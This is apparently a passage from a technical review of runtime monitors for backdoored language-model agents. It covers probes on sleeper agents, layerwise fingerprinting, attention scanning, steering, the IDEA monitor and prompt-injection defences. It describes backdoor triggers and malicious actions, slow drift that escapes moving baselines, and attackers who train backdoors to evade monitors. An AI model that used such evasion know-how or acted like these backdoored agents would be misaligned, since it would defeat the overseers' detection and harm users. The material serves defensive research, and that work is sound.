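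They prove that a sufficiently slow change can shift the group by a limited amount under a moving baseline while the alarm rate stays close to its clean level. They also prove that a legitimate change larger than $k$ standard deviations will almost certainly raise a false alarm under a fixed baseline if the baseline is long enough, but they do not prove that a fixed baseline is secure. A Shewhart chart with fixed limits will also miss many readings whose shift is smaller than those limits, so a fixed baseline can be secure only in the sense that it detects drift that eventually becomes large.

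The result about slow change rests on five assumptions. The first two are that clean readings are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, and that extreme readings are rare. The other three are that the expected shift in the group is proportional to the number of bad answers, up to a cap; that random variation around that shift shrinks as the number of compromised agents grows; and that the effect of the bad answers on each reading scales with how often the sleepers give them. Helm and colleagues state these last three as conditions and do not derive them from observed agents. The theorem also requires a minimum number of compromised agents, which depends on the size of the shift, but the five-agent simulations had only one.

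The first assumption is the most problematic. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold in practice or in their simulations, but they expect the results to extend to readings with some dependence over time. If clean readings came from one unchanging distribution, however, an operator would need only a fixed baseline, not a moving one. The proof therefore leaves out the drift that makes the trade-off a problem. The conclusion probably still holds with drift because the cancellation behind the lemma is simple, and the simulations, which include drift, also support it.

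A fixed baseline should work well for a coding agent with fixed weights, no memory between runs and a stable set of tools, because its legitimate behavior changes little. An agent that keeps notes and talks to other agents will drift away from a fixed baseline. Its operator could update the limits only after someone has reviewed the recent runs. Helm and colleagues did not test this. They suggest running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together, because one may catch a change that the other misses.

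They conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can meet both requirements against every adversary. They also conjecture that for any particular slow change, some monitor would detect it. They expect the trade-off to hold even for a monitor that can read hidden states, tool calls or memory writes, but this is still an open question.

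## Experiments that read the model's internal states

A language model's hidden states start to change when it reads a trigger, so a monitor that reads those states can raise an alarm before the model writes the attacker's action. On single prompts, these monitors catch most of the backdoors researchers have tried. The most extensively tested monitor also blocks about one in seven clean prompts, which is far too many for an agent that takes dozens of steps. None of the language-model detection experiments described below ran a whole agent.

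### Linear probes on sleeper agents

A linear probe scores a hidden state by how far it lies along one fixed direction. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested such probes on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. The main test used a model equivalent to Claude 2, backdoored to insert flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

The team built the probe from two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. One continued with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. The method has three steps:

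1. Run both texts through the model and record the hidden state at the last token, at a layer in the middle of the network.
2. Subtract one from the other to get a direction, $w = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$.
3. For each new prompt, record the hidden state $h$ at the last token and compute the score $w \cdot h$. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

Because the probe reads only the prompt, it cannot rely on flaws in the code the model goes on to write.

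Anthropic measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. The probe reached 99.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Probes built from similar questions also exceeded 99%, as did one built from 50 questions that Claude wrote. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents the team tested, including those that reply with a hostile sentence.

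On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe could not separate triggered prompts from clean ones, so the signal came from the backdoor. The content of the question mattered less than one might expect, since probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Finding it required knowing which prompts were triggered. Many directions could separate triggered from clean coding prompts because the model's internal states differed so much between the two. At about 45% of the model's depth, this difference was the largest source of variation among coding prompts.

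This model misbehaved only on coding questions. Non-coding questions got about the same probe score with the 2024 trigger as without it, so the probe was tracking the coming behaviour rather than the trigger alone. It would therefore have avoided the problem raised in *LLM Forensics* of alarms set off by triggers that have no effect.

An AUROC of 99.3% doesn't establish how well a runtime monitor would work at a low false-positive rate, because it averages performance over all possible thresholds. If the monitor flags 1% of clean prompts, its detection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. If it flags 0.01%, roughly the rate needed for half of the alarms to be real in the earlier example, its detection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Anthropic's plots show two well-separated groups of scores, so the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was probably high.

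Anthropic also warned that the strong signal might be an artifact of how the team inserted the backdoors, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive without anyone inserting the behaviour. This warning matters less for the backdoors discussed here, because an attacker also has to insert them, though perhaps by a different method.

### A backdoored agent in a game

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) studied agents that act over many steps. The agents were small networks trained by reinforcement learning to play simple games, not language models.

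Vyas and colleagues first showed that an existing defence can fail when it examines only what the agent sees. The defence learns what clean game images have in common and removes everything else from each new image. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall with a ball, it removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen. When the researchers instead used a missing tile, in an arrangement that looks ordinary but cannot practically arise during play, the defence left the trigger in place and the agent's performance did not recover.

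They then tested detection in a different game, in which an agent must cross a small grid without stepping into lava. The trigger was three extra lava squares that formed a cross with the main wall of lava. When it appeared, the backdoored agent walked into the lava. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 games, the same as a clean agent.

The detector resembled the one in *BadActs*. The team recorded each neuron's output over 10,000 clean games and took the 2nd to 98th percentile as its normal range. The detector counted how many outputs in a game fell outside their normal range and flagged the game if the count was too high. It flagged 92% of games that contained the trigger and 3% of clean ones.

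Those figures are probably optimistic. Vyas and colleagues tried nine classifiers with 80 thresholds each and reported the most effective. Judging effectiveness requires triggered games, which a real defender would not have. The rates are also per game, and the team did not report whether the alarm came before the agent stepped into the lava, so the detection delay is unknown.

### How Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting works

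Anthropic's probe depends on guessing which question will reveal the misbehaviour. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), by Min and colleagues, needs only clean examples and measures how unusual the model's processing is.

A language model passes its hidden state through a stack of layers, each of which modifies it. Min and colleagues reasoned that these modifications follow a regular pattern on clean prompts, and that a trigger disrupts the pattern somewhere in the stack. LCF therefore measures how the hidden state changes from each layer to the next. It takes all its measurements at the last token of the prompt, while the model is reading its input.

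1. **Difference between adjacent layers.** With $h_\ell$ as the hidden state at layer $\ell$, the change is $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$. In Llama-3-8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers for each of 32 layers.

2. **Score per layer.** LCF compares each number with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on clean prompts, and combines the results into a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations:

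$$s_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,j} - \mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}}\right)^2}$$

3. **Common scale.** Some layers have larger scores than others even on clean prompts, so LCF converts each layer's score to a z-score, $z_\ell$.

4. **Aggregation across layers.** A second Mahalanobis distance combines the layers, this time with their correlations:

$$D = \sqrt{(z - \bar z)^\top P\,(z - \bar z)}$$

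Here $z$ is the list of layer scores, $\bar z$ is its clean mean, and $P$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix.

5. **Threshold.** For each of 200 clean examples, LCF estimates the covariance matrix from the other 199 and scores the example that was left out. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, for a target of 10% false positives.

Dividing by $\sigma$ in the second step gives most weight to numbers that hardly vary on clean prompts. A number with a standard deviation of 0.01 that moves by 0.05 adds 25 to the sum, while one with a standard deviation of 1 has to move by 5 to add as much. Min and colleagues found that triggers cause large shifts in the numbers that normally vary little.

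Combining scores layer by layer also leaves fewer values to estimate. For a model with 48 layers, the covariance matrix of the scores has 1,176 distinct entries, while the covariance matrix of a single hidden state has millions. Even 1,176 is a lot to estimate from 200 examples, so LCF uses shrinkage and sets its strength with the standard Ledoit–Wolf formula.

The LCF check finishes before the first output token. If $D$ exceeds the threshold, the serving software returns a fixed message and the model writes nothing. Otherwise the output goes through unchanged. The team timed two models, and the check slowed both by less than 0.1%. For an agent, an alarm at this point would come before the model proposed a tool call, early enough to prevent harm that takes only one step.

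### Results on 56 backdoors

Min and colleagues fine-tuned four open models to plant backdoors that made them either insult the user or refuse a harmless request. Five of the seven kinds of attack used a single trigger: an odd word, an opening phrase, a stated year, a particular sentence structure or an archaic style. The other two used several triggers, either combined in one prompt or selected at random. The team tested all 56 combinations of model, behaviour and attack, each on about 200 triggered and 200 clean prompts.

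Without a monitor, the attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of triggered prompts on average. The table shows how often they still succeeded with LCF running. The main averages omit one combination on Llama-3 and one on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Model | Attacks that still succeed | With omitted combinations included | Clean prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
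| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

Both omitted combinations paired the insults with randomly selected triggers, and in each, about 77% of the attacks got past LCF. Min and colleagues left them out because these models also misbehaved on clean prompts, so their internal states looked much alike on triggered and clean inputs. The omission is defensible because ordinary testing would expose a model that insults people without a trigger. But a subtler fault, such as occasional insecure code, might escape testing and still spoil the calibration. The averages that include these models are therefore the safer guide to what an operator could expect from an unknown model.

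LCF also had trouble with some backdoors that stayed properly hidden. On Llama-3, 30% of attacks with combined triggers and 12% of those triggered by an odd word still produced a refusal. On Qwen2.5-14B, 10% of attacks triggered by a stated year still produced an insult, although a single layer separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 98.9%. Aggregating across layers had diluted a strong signal from a few layers with noise from the rest.

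Reading a single layer would not have been a reliable fix. Min and colleagues tested a version that read only the third layer from the end. It cut the share of attacks missed in the two Llama-3 failures to 0.5% and 1%, but it missed 41.5% in another Llama-3 combination and 70% in one on Qwen2.5-7B. The most informative layer was usually in the last third of Gemma-2 and most often in the middle third of Llama-3, and an operator who has never seen the trigger cannot know which layer to choose.

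*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* located the trigger's representation in the first quarter of the layers, earlier than most of the signals LCF found. The two results are compatible because LCF reads the last token of the prompt, where the model prepares its reply, so it probably detects the trigger's effect more than the model's recognition of the trigger.

Min and colleagues compared LCF with CleanGen, which runs a clean model beside the suspect one and compares their word choices. CleanGen did better on Llama-3, where 1.3% of attacks still succeeded, but worse on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2, at 3.7% and 12.3%. It also needs twice the memory and a clean model that the operator trusts. Removing the backdoors was harder than detecting them. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2 still succeeded more than 99% of the time after the models were fine-tuned on 100 clean examples.

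The insults and refusals in these tests were short and formulaic. An agent's backdoor would more often produce a tool call that fits the task, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found weaker internal signs when the output had to vary. LCF may therefore detect such backdoors less often. Anthropic's result with insecure code is some evidence that the signal can persist when the behaviour is more complex.

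### What an alarm means

LCF also flags attacks on models with no backdoor. Min and colleagues tested it on such models using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It flagged 92% to 100% of the jailbreaks that told the model to play an unrestricted AI. It also flagged every prompt injection written as ordinary text, whether in an email or in a question about code. Injected code was easy to detect in emails but harder to detect among other code, where LCF caught only 43% of cases on Llama-3.

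This breadth is useful to an operator who wants to stop any kind of attack, but an alarm does not identify the cause. If the cause is a backdoor in the weights, the operator has to replace the model, whereas after a prompt injection, discarding a web page may be enough. The most affected layers are a clue to the cause, since jailbreaks disturbed mainly the early layers, injections the middle ones and backdoors the later ones. Min and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and several injections in the questions about code had their strongest effect in late layers.

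LCF also raised alarms on harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, flagging 27% of them for Llama-3 and 92% for Qwen2.5-14B. These requests differ from the ordinary instructions used for calibration, and harmless but unfamiliar work could cause alarms for the same reason. Calibration on general instructions did not carry over to emails or code questions, so the team had to recalibrate LCF on clean examples of each. Even then, it blocked 13% to 19% of clean inputs.

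### False alarms over a long run

A false-positive rate of 12% to 16% of clean prompts might be tolerable for a chatbot that asks the user to rephrase, but a similar rate per step would severely disrupt an agent. At 15% per step, with independent errors, a clean run has a 90% chance of at least one false alarm within 14 steps and is almost certain to have one within 50. If every alarm stopped the agent, more than half of all clean runs would end by the fifth step.

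Nearly all the alarms would be false as well. If one step in 10,000 is an activation and the monitor catches 99% of them, about one alarm in 1,500 would be real.

In practice, an unusual document stays in the agent's context and may raise the score at every later step, so false alarms would probably be concentrated in fewer runs. A trigger also stays in the context, so if the monitor misses it at first, it may still raise an alarm later.

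The 10% false-alarm target is part of the problem. With 200 calibration examples, an operator could aim for 1%, and LCF might still detect most attacks at that level on Gemma-2 and the two Qwen models, where Min and colleagues' plots show good separation over a range of thresholds. However, they report the share of attacks that still succeed only for the 10% target. Holding false alarms to 1% of 50-step runs would require a rate of 0.02% per step, which is 750 times lower than 15% and far too low to certify with 200 examples.

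All these results come from single prompts. Min and colleagues describe agents as one use for LCF, but they never ran one through a series of tool calls. In principle, LCF suits agents well because it could check the new input the model reads at every step. However, an agent's context fills with logs, web pages and its own earlier actions, and its clean hidden states may vary much more than a chatbot's. A trigger could also first appear in text the model writes itself, such as a date it works out while reasoning. LCF could not detect that trigger until the next step, after the harness had carried out the action. Kou and colleagues tested a hidden-state monitor, IDEA, on agents, but it checks whether the agent's action still follows its instruction rather than whether its processing is unusual.

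### Attackers who know the monitor

Min and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew exactly how LCF worked and trained the backdoor to evade it. They tested this with three of the attacks on Llama-3. Moderate effort to evade LCF did not help the attacker. At the highest effort tested, one attack got past LCF on about three-quarters of triggered prompts, while the other two still failed more than 80% of the time.

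The single-layer version did much worse, and nearly all the attacks got past it at the highest effort. Disguising a backdoor at every layer seems harder than disguising it at one. Three attacks on one model are not enough to show how far this protection extends. LCF's low rates in the main tests apply only to attackers who don't try to hide.

### Attention to trigger tokens

A monitor could also look for a known sign of a trigger, such as the separation between trigger and prompt that Bullwinkel and colleagues found. It appears in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. These amounts can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it draws on. Because the model reads from left to right, a normal grid is filled in below the diagonal, forming one triangle.

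When a trigger came before the prompt, the grid showed two smaller triangles. The trigger's tokens drew on one another and the prompt's tokens did the same, but the block between them was nearly empty. Microsoft, where the team works, calls this a "double triangle". The scanner measures how empty the block is:

$$\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

Here the first $X$ of $N$ tokens are the suspected trigger, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over several layers. A low value suggests a real trigger.

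The average over all attention heads can be close to zero even though the trigger controls the output, because a few heads could carry the trigger information to the reply without changing the average much.

The scanner runs before deployment and applies this measure to a short list of suspicious strings, each placed before a test prompt. A runtime monitor would have to search the whole context, because the trigger's start and end would be unknown. A context of 10,000 tokens contains nearly 100,000 passages of up to ten tokens, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate per passage would flag about 1,000 passages even if the context contained no trigger. Harmless passages, such as an irrelevant paragraph on a web page, may also receive little attention from other tokens in an agent's context.

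The scanner detected five of the six models trained to write insecure code, although the pattern was weaker in these models. It combined attention with two other measures and then checked whether each candidate trigger made the code less secure, so attention alone might not have been enough. Microsoft notes that the method requires the model's files.

### Why a signal that detects need not disable

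If a probe can locate a backdoor's effect inside the model, an operator could try to cancel that effect and let the agent continue. The usual technique is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Min and colleagues mention steering as a natural extension of LCF.

In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reported an attempt to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers were concerned about the thousands of models that individuals upload to the model-sharing site Hugging Face after removing the models' tendency to refuse requests. Anyone who makes such a change could also add a backdoor.

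Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from six questions in Anthropic's post on probes, and it worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but an operator who knew the trigger could filter it out instead of steering the model. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

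This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because detection works with a much less accurate direction than steering needs. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between triggered and clean hidden states, and let $w$ be a probe direction of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ to it. The average scores of the two groups differ by $|\Delta|\cos\theta$. If the operator steers along $w$ by exactly that amount, the average scores match, but the average states still differ by $|\Delta|\sin\theta$ in directions the probe does not measure.

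Suppose $\cos\theta$ is 0.3 and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of $0.05\,|\Delta|$. The two groups are then six standard deviations apart, so the probe separates them almost perfectly. But steering along the same direction leaves 95% of the difference in place. Steering harder does not reduce what remains, and it moves the hidden state away from the states the model normally produces.

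The location of a correction also matters, because a correction at one point doesn't prevent the model from using the trigger elsewhere. Anthropic's probe reads the last token of the prompt at one layer. The trigger's tokens are still in the context, and the model can draw on them again at later layers and with every new word it writes.

There is also evidence that models do not respond to steering in a simple, proportional way. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. In another experiment, two vectors each steered toward their own task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated one. Steering along a direction that reliably indicates a backdoor may therefore have unpredictable effects.

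In audits, too, detecting a backdoor is easier than identifying it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at ICML 2026, tested a range of methods on a benchmark of poisoned models. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what its backdoor was.

An operator can act on an alarm without disabling the backdoor or knowing what it does, because the harness can block the next tool call whatever the model writes.

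## Experiments that test whether the action still follows the instruction

A monitor that looks for unusual hidden states also raises alarms on unusual but harmless work. An alternative is to test whether the agent's action still depends on the user's instruction. Changing the instruction should change the action on a clean step, but it has less effect on a triggered step, where something else, such as a picture on the screen, determines the action.

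IDEA, Kou and colleagues' monitor for agents that operate a screen, changes the instruction and parts of the screen and measures how the model's hidden state responds. At a target false-positive rate of 1% of clean steps, it detected activations before the agent acted, catching 97.2% on average and 89.8% in the worst of five attacks. ReAgent, from Li, Liang and colleagues' *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), prompts the agent's own model to check whether the instruction, stated reasoning and actions agree. It missed between 2% and 48% of attacks, depending on the task and the model, and some of its alarms come only after the task is finished.

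### What determines the action

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to open the settings. A clean agent taps the Settings icon, and would tap somewhere else if the user asked for the calendar. If a picture in the corner of the screen has triggered a backdoor, the agent taps the attacker's button whichever app the user asks for, and obeys the user again only when the picture is gone.

Kou and colleagues express this in terms of probabilities. Suppose that with the trigger present, the attacker's action has a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ under every instruction, and that removing the trigger reduces this probability to at most $q$. Changing the instruction then changes the log-probability of the action by at most

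$$\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

while removing the trigger changes it by at least

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{q}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $q = 0.02$, the instruction can shift the log-probability by at most 0.05, while the trigger shifts it by at least 3.9.

An operator doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's action, so IDEA instead measures how far the hidden state moves. The proof doesn't cover this substitution, so the support for it comes from the experiments.

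### How IDEA audits a step

IDEA reads the hidden state in the model's last layer at the point where the model is about to write its action. It measures every distance relative to the spread of clean steps. The audit has five stages:

1. **Gate.** IDEA computes the Mahalanobis distance between this hidden state and the clean mean. If the distance is below a threshold that about 5% of clean steps exceed, the audit ends without an alarm.

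2. **Redirected instructions.** IDEA replaces the user's instruction with up to four others, each telling the agent to click a different visible element. It keeps only those that make the model more likely to click the named element. The median distance that the hidden state moves is the instruction effect, $S$.

3. **Removed regions.** IDEA picks up to four regions of the screen that seem to have influenced the output most, and replaces each in turn with a blurred version. The largest movement of the hidden state is the region effect, $E$.

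4. **Comparison with clean steps.** Both effects grow as a step becomes more unusual, even with no trigger present. On clean steps, a doubling of the distance from the clean mean went with a rise of roughly 33% to 41% in the instruction effect. IDEA therefore fits a line to each effect on clean steps and computes two residuals:

$$u = \frac{\log(E+c)-\hat e(n)}{\sigma_E}, \qquad v = \frac{\hat s(n)-\log(S+c)}{\sigma_S}$$

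Here $\hat e(n)$ and $\hat s(n)$ are the values the lines predict for a clean step at distance $n$, $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of clean steps around those lines, and $c$ is a small constant. A positive $u$ means that one region has too much influence, and a positive $v$ means that the instruction has too little.

5. **Alarm.** The final score is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\max(u,0)^2+\max(v,0)^2}$$

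IDEA raises an alarm if $\rho$ exceeds a conformal threshold, which it sets using clean steps not used in the earlier stages. Either residual alone can raise the alarm, because a negative value of one cannot cancel a positive value of the other.

When an alarm goes off, IDEA stops the step and passes it to a person, along with the proposed action and the region that had the largest effect. IDEA does not have the agent retry, because a compromised model could repeat the attack.

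### A clean step and a triggered step

Suppose the phone agent is about to tap Settings on an ordinary home screen, and the gate distance is 40. That is below the gate threshold of 50.6 in one of Kou and colleagues' runs, so the audit would end there and the tap would go ahead.

On a rarely seen screen, the distance might be 55, and IDEA would run the full audit. If the instruction and the regions had about as much influence as they do on other unusual clean steps, the residuals might be $u = 0.3$ and $v = -0.2$. The score would be 0.3, below that run's alarm threshold of 0.64.

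In a real triggered step, an icon in the bottom-right corner had set off a backdoor that makes the agent click a fixed point. The gate distance was 150.6, about three times the threshold. Redirecting the instruction moved the hidden state by 94.9, and blurring the most influential region moved it by 155.1. For a step this far from the clean mean, the region effect was 4.40 standard deviations too large and the instruction effect was 5.54 too small. The score was therefore $\sqrt{4.40^2 + 5.54^2}$, or 7.07, about 11 times the alarm threshold. The region that IDEA returned overlapped the icon.

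IDEA can use a low alarm threshold, 0.64 standard deviations, because its gate has already excluded about 95% of clean steps. It can flag up to one in five of the clean steps that pass the gate and still keep false alarms to 1% of all clean steps.

### Five attacks and 13 other detectors

Kou and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters that reads both images and text. They tested the models on single steps recorded from Android phone tasks. Each attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of triggered steps, and the backdoored models did ordinary work about as well as a clean one. The table shows the share of activations that IDEA and the Mahalanobis distance alone each detected at two target false-positive rates. It counts only steps on which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

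| Attack | Trigger and action | IDEA, 1% | Distance alone, 1% | IDEA, 0.5% | Distance alone, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Icon in a corner; clicks a fixed point | 100% | 99.9% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| Popup | Banner; clicks the banner | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| TypeText | Icon in a corner; types the attacker's text | 99.9% | 100% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| Grounding | Icon in a random place; clicks the icon | 96.2% | 53.2% | 70.2% | 27.6% |
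| Adaptive-Blend | Faint image over the whole screen; clicks the attacker's target | 89.8% | 89.1% | 56.9% | 71.3% |
| Average | | 97.2% | 88.4% | 84.4% | 78.8% |

At the 1% target, the measured false-positive rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% of clean steps.

Distance alone was enough to detect the Patch, Popup and TypeText attacks, so IDEA's advantage comes almost entirely from Grounding. In that attack the target moves from screen to screen, and the hidden state stays close to those of clean steps. IDEA can still detect it because the instruction no longer controls the action. A version of IDEA that used only $v$ detected 96.5% of Grounding activations, compared with 43.5% for a version that used only $u$.

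Adaptive-Blend showed the opposite pattern. Its model had learned to obey redirected instructions even with the trigger on screen, so $v$ alone detected 17.8% of activations and $u$ alone detected 94.9%. Their sum detected 48.5%, because a strongly negative $v$ cancelled the evidence from $u$. Either residual can therefore raise the alarm on its own.

When a screen offers fewer than two usable redirects, IDEA cannot measure the instruction effect and substitutes the median from clean steps. On a very unusual step, that median is lower than the line predicts, so the substitution itself produces a positive $v$. IDEA made this substitution on about a quarter of Grounding activations, but that does not explain the result, since IDEA detected 98.1% of the activations with measured values and 90.7% of the others. The same substitution could add false alarms on unusual clean screens with few labelled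 elements.

Kou and colleagues adapted 13 detectors for comparison. The best one measured how much of the hidden state lay outside the main directions in which clean steps vary. Its average detection rate was 89.4%, but it caught only 58% of Grounding activations. Six others, which distort the input or measure the model's uncertainty about its output, caught less than 10% of activations in every attack.

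In a separate test, the team asked each backdoored model whether the screenshot or its own proposed action looked suspicious. At the 1% target, this caught 48.1% of triggered steps in the Popup attack and at most 2.8% of those in the other attacks. A small model trained to click and type may be a poor judge, but the result is a reason for caution about any method that relies on the suspect agent to examine itself.

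Kou and colleagues point out one flaw in this comparison. The triggered screenshots came from tasks used to train the backdoored models, while the clean ones came from other tasks, so some of the difference in scores could reflect the tasks rather than the trigger.

### Tests on two held-out models

Kou and colleagues chose the formula for $\rho$ after seeing results on all five attacks, so the table above partly measures how well they fitted the formula to those attacks. They then froze the code and tested two more backdoored models.

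One was the same 3-billion-parameter model with a new full-screen trigger made of random noise. IDEA detected 97.5% of 989 activations, with false alarms on 0.9% of clean steps. The other was OS-Atlas-Base-7B, a larger model built for operating screens, with the Grounding attack. IDEA detected 88.3% of activations in this case, with false alarms on 0.8% of clean steps.

An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would have done better with IDEA than with distance alone or an earlier version of IDEA, although IDEA was not the best method on either model. Distance alone detected 99.8% of activations with the noise trigger but only 30.1% on OS-Atlas. The earlier version, which compared the region and instruction effects directly, detected 22.8% with the noise trigger and 94.8% on OS-Atlas.

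The team had to run the noise-trigger test twice. In the first attempt, they forgot to resize the screenshots as they had during training, and the backdoor never activated. They set the rules for a single repeat before running it, and reported both attempts.

### Stricter targets and calibration data

When the target false-positive rate was halved from 1% to 0.5%, IDEA's average detection rate fell from 97.2% to 84.4%, and its rate on Adaptive-Blend fell below the rate for distance alone. The alarm threshold was calibrated on about 250 to 360 clean steps, and only one in 20 of them passed the gate, so at 0.5% the threshold depended on one or two scores. Kou and colleagues claim reliable detection only at the 1% target.

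On long tasks, even a 1% false-alarm rate per step can interrupt many clean runs. More clean data might make a stricter threshold workable, but the drop in detection at 0.5% suggests that it would still lower detection somewhat.

The method needs about 400 clean steps for calibration, in addition to those used to estimate the clean mean and spread. With 400, it detected 95.2% of Grounding activations and 88.3% of Adaptive-Blend activations, close to the results with the full set of about 600. With 200, it detected 89.1% and 71.5%. The Adaptive-Blend result also varied widely between random draws of the 200 steps, so an operator with that little data could get a detection rate well above or below the average.

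### Time before the action

The 3-billion-parameter agent takes about 0.65 seconds to read a screen and propose an action. The gate adds 0.034 seconds. The full audit adds another 0.79 seconds, but only about 3% of clean steps in the timing tests needed it, so the average clean step took 9% to 10% longer. A triggered step took about 1.4 seconds in total.

Both checks finish before the harness carries out the action, so when IDEA catches an activation, the detection delay is zero steps and the alarm comes early enough to prevent even harm that takes a single click. TeCo, a detector that reruns the agent on up to 25 distorted copies of the screenshot, took 13 to 15 seconds per step and detected almost nothing.

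### Whether the alarm follows the backdoor or the picture

A monitor for screen agents could appear to detect backdoors when it is only reacting to strange images. To rule this out, Kou and colleagues showed three of the triggers to a model without a backdoor. The IDEA monitor raised alarms on 0.8% to 1.2% of those steps, only slightly more than the 0.6% on screens without a trigger. Harmless icons, harmless banners and four kinds of image change, including inverted colours and heavy compression, did not raise the false-alarm rate.

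Another experiment tested backdoored models on triggers that belonged to other attacks. The Adaptive-Blend model ignored the Patch icon, and IDEA raised alarms on 0.8% of steps. The TypeText trigger contained the same icon that the Grounding model had learned to click. When shown this trigger, the Grounding model clicked inside it on 89.9% of steps, and IDEA raised alarms on 89.6%. The alarms therefore depended on whether the backdoor was active rather than on whether an unfamiliar image was present.

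IDEA sometimes raises an alarm when the trigger is present but the attacker's action does not follow. It did so on 63.5% of the 101 steps where the Grounding model failed to click inside that trigger. In the failed first attempt with the noise trigger, it flagged 7.3% of triggered steps although the backdoor never activated, compared with about 1% of clean steps. IDEA seems to detect the trigger's effect on the hidden state, which usually but not always leads to the attacker's action. This is mostly an advantage for an operator, because an alarm on a step where the trigger fails to produce that action still reveals that the model has a backdoor.

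IDEA cannot distinguish a backdoor from an injected pop-up that fools a clean agent, because in both cases something other than the instruction controls the action. A person can use the region IDEA returns to help decide which it is. The centre of that region fell inside the trigger on 86% to 99% of correct alarms for Patch, Grounding and Popup, but on only 49% for TypeText. No single region is informative for a full-screen trigger.

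### Limits of the evidence for IDEA

Nearly all the results come from one small model. Kou and colleagues also tested the Patch attack on three models with 7 billion parameters, using a less strict division of the data. IDEA detected 92.1% to 100% of activations, but it also flagged 1.2% to 2.3% of clean steps, which exceeded the target false-positive rate on all three models. Patch is also one of the easiest attacks to detect, so these tests don't show that the method works on large models in general.

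IDEA needs the model's weights, and the team did not test an attacker who trains a backdoor to keep the IDEA score low. IDEA also assumes that the trigger is on the screen. If the trigger were a word in the user's request, replacing the request would remove it, and the agent would obey the new instruction as a clean agent does. The instruction effect would look normal even though the original request had activated the backdoor.

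### Similar tests for prompt injection

*MELON* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that read text and call tools, to protect clean models from prompt injection. It replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt and compares the resulting tool calls with the original ones. If the agent still makes the same call, the user's task was probably not the reason for it.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure the influence of each part of the context by leaving it out:

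$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

Here $Y$ is the proposed action, $C$ is the whole context, and $X$ is either the user's request or one piece of outside text. The request usually had the most influence on clean steps, but in a successful injection the request's influence fell close to zero and a single piece of outside text dominated.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's task but rewrites the outside text so that it no longer reads like a command. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text mentions sending a report. The agent runs again on the rewritten text, and the harness blocks any tool call that the second run does not support. This stopped every attack from four standard sets of injections. Attackers who knew the defence and had 200 attempts per task succeeded in 6.6% of cases on one model and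 9.8% on another. The check roughly tripled the time per task.

None of these experiments tested backdoors, and some of the methods would probably not work against them. AttriGuard's rewriting preserves facts, so a trigger such as a date would remain in the second run, and the malicious call would pass. To save time, Kim and colleagues measure influence with a smaller substitute model, which would not react to the trigger if the backdoor were hidden in the agent's own weights. MELON is a better fit because it leaves the outside text in place and reruns the agent itself. But it replaces the task with a neutral prompt, which might not activate a backdoor limited to a certain kind of work, as in the sleeper agents that misbehaved only on coding questions.

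### ReAgent: comparing instruction, reasoning and action

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, notes that few defences exist specifically for agent backdoors and includes ReAgent among them. ReAgent needs no access to hidden states. It works with agents that write down a thought before each action, and makes two comparisons:

1. At each step, the agent's model judges whether the action matches the thought that came before it.
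2. When the task is finished, the model reads all the thoughts, guesses what instruction the user gave, and judges whether that guess matches the real instruction.

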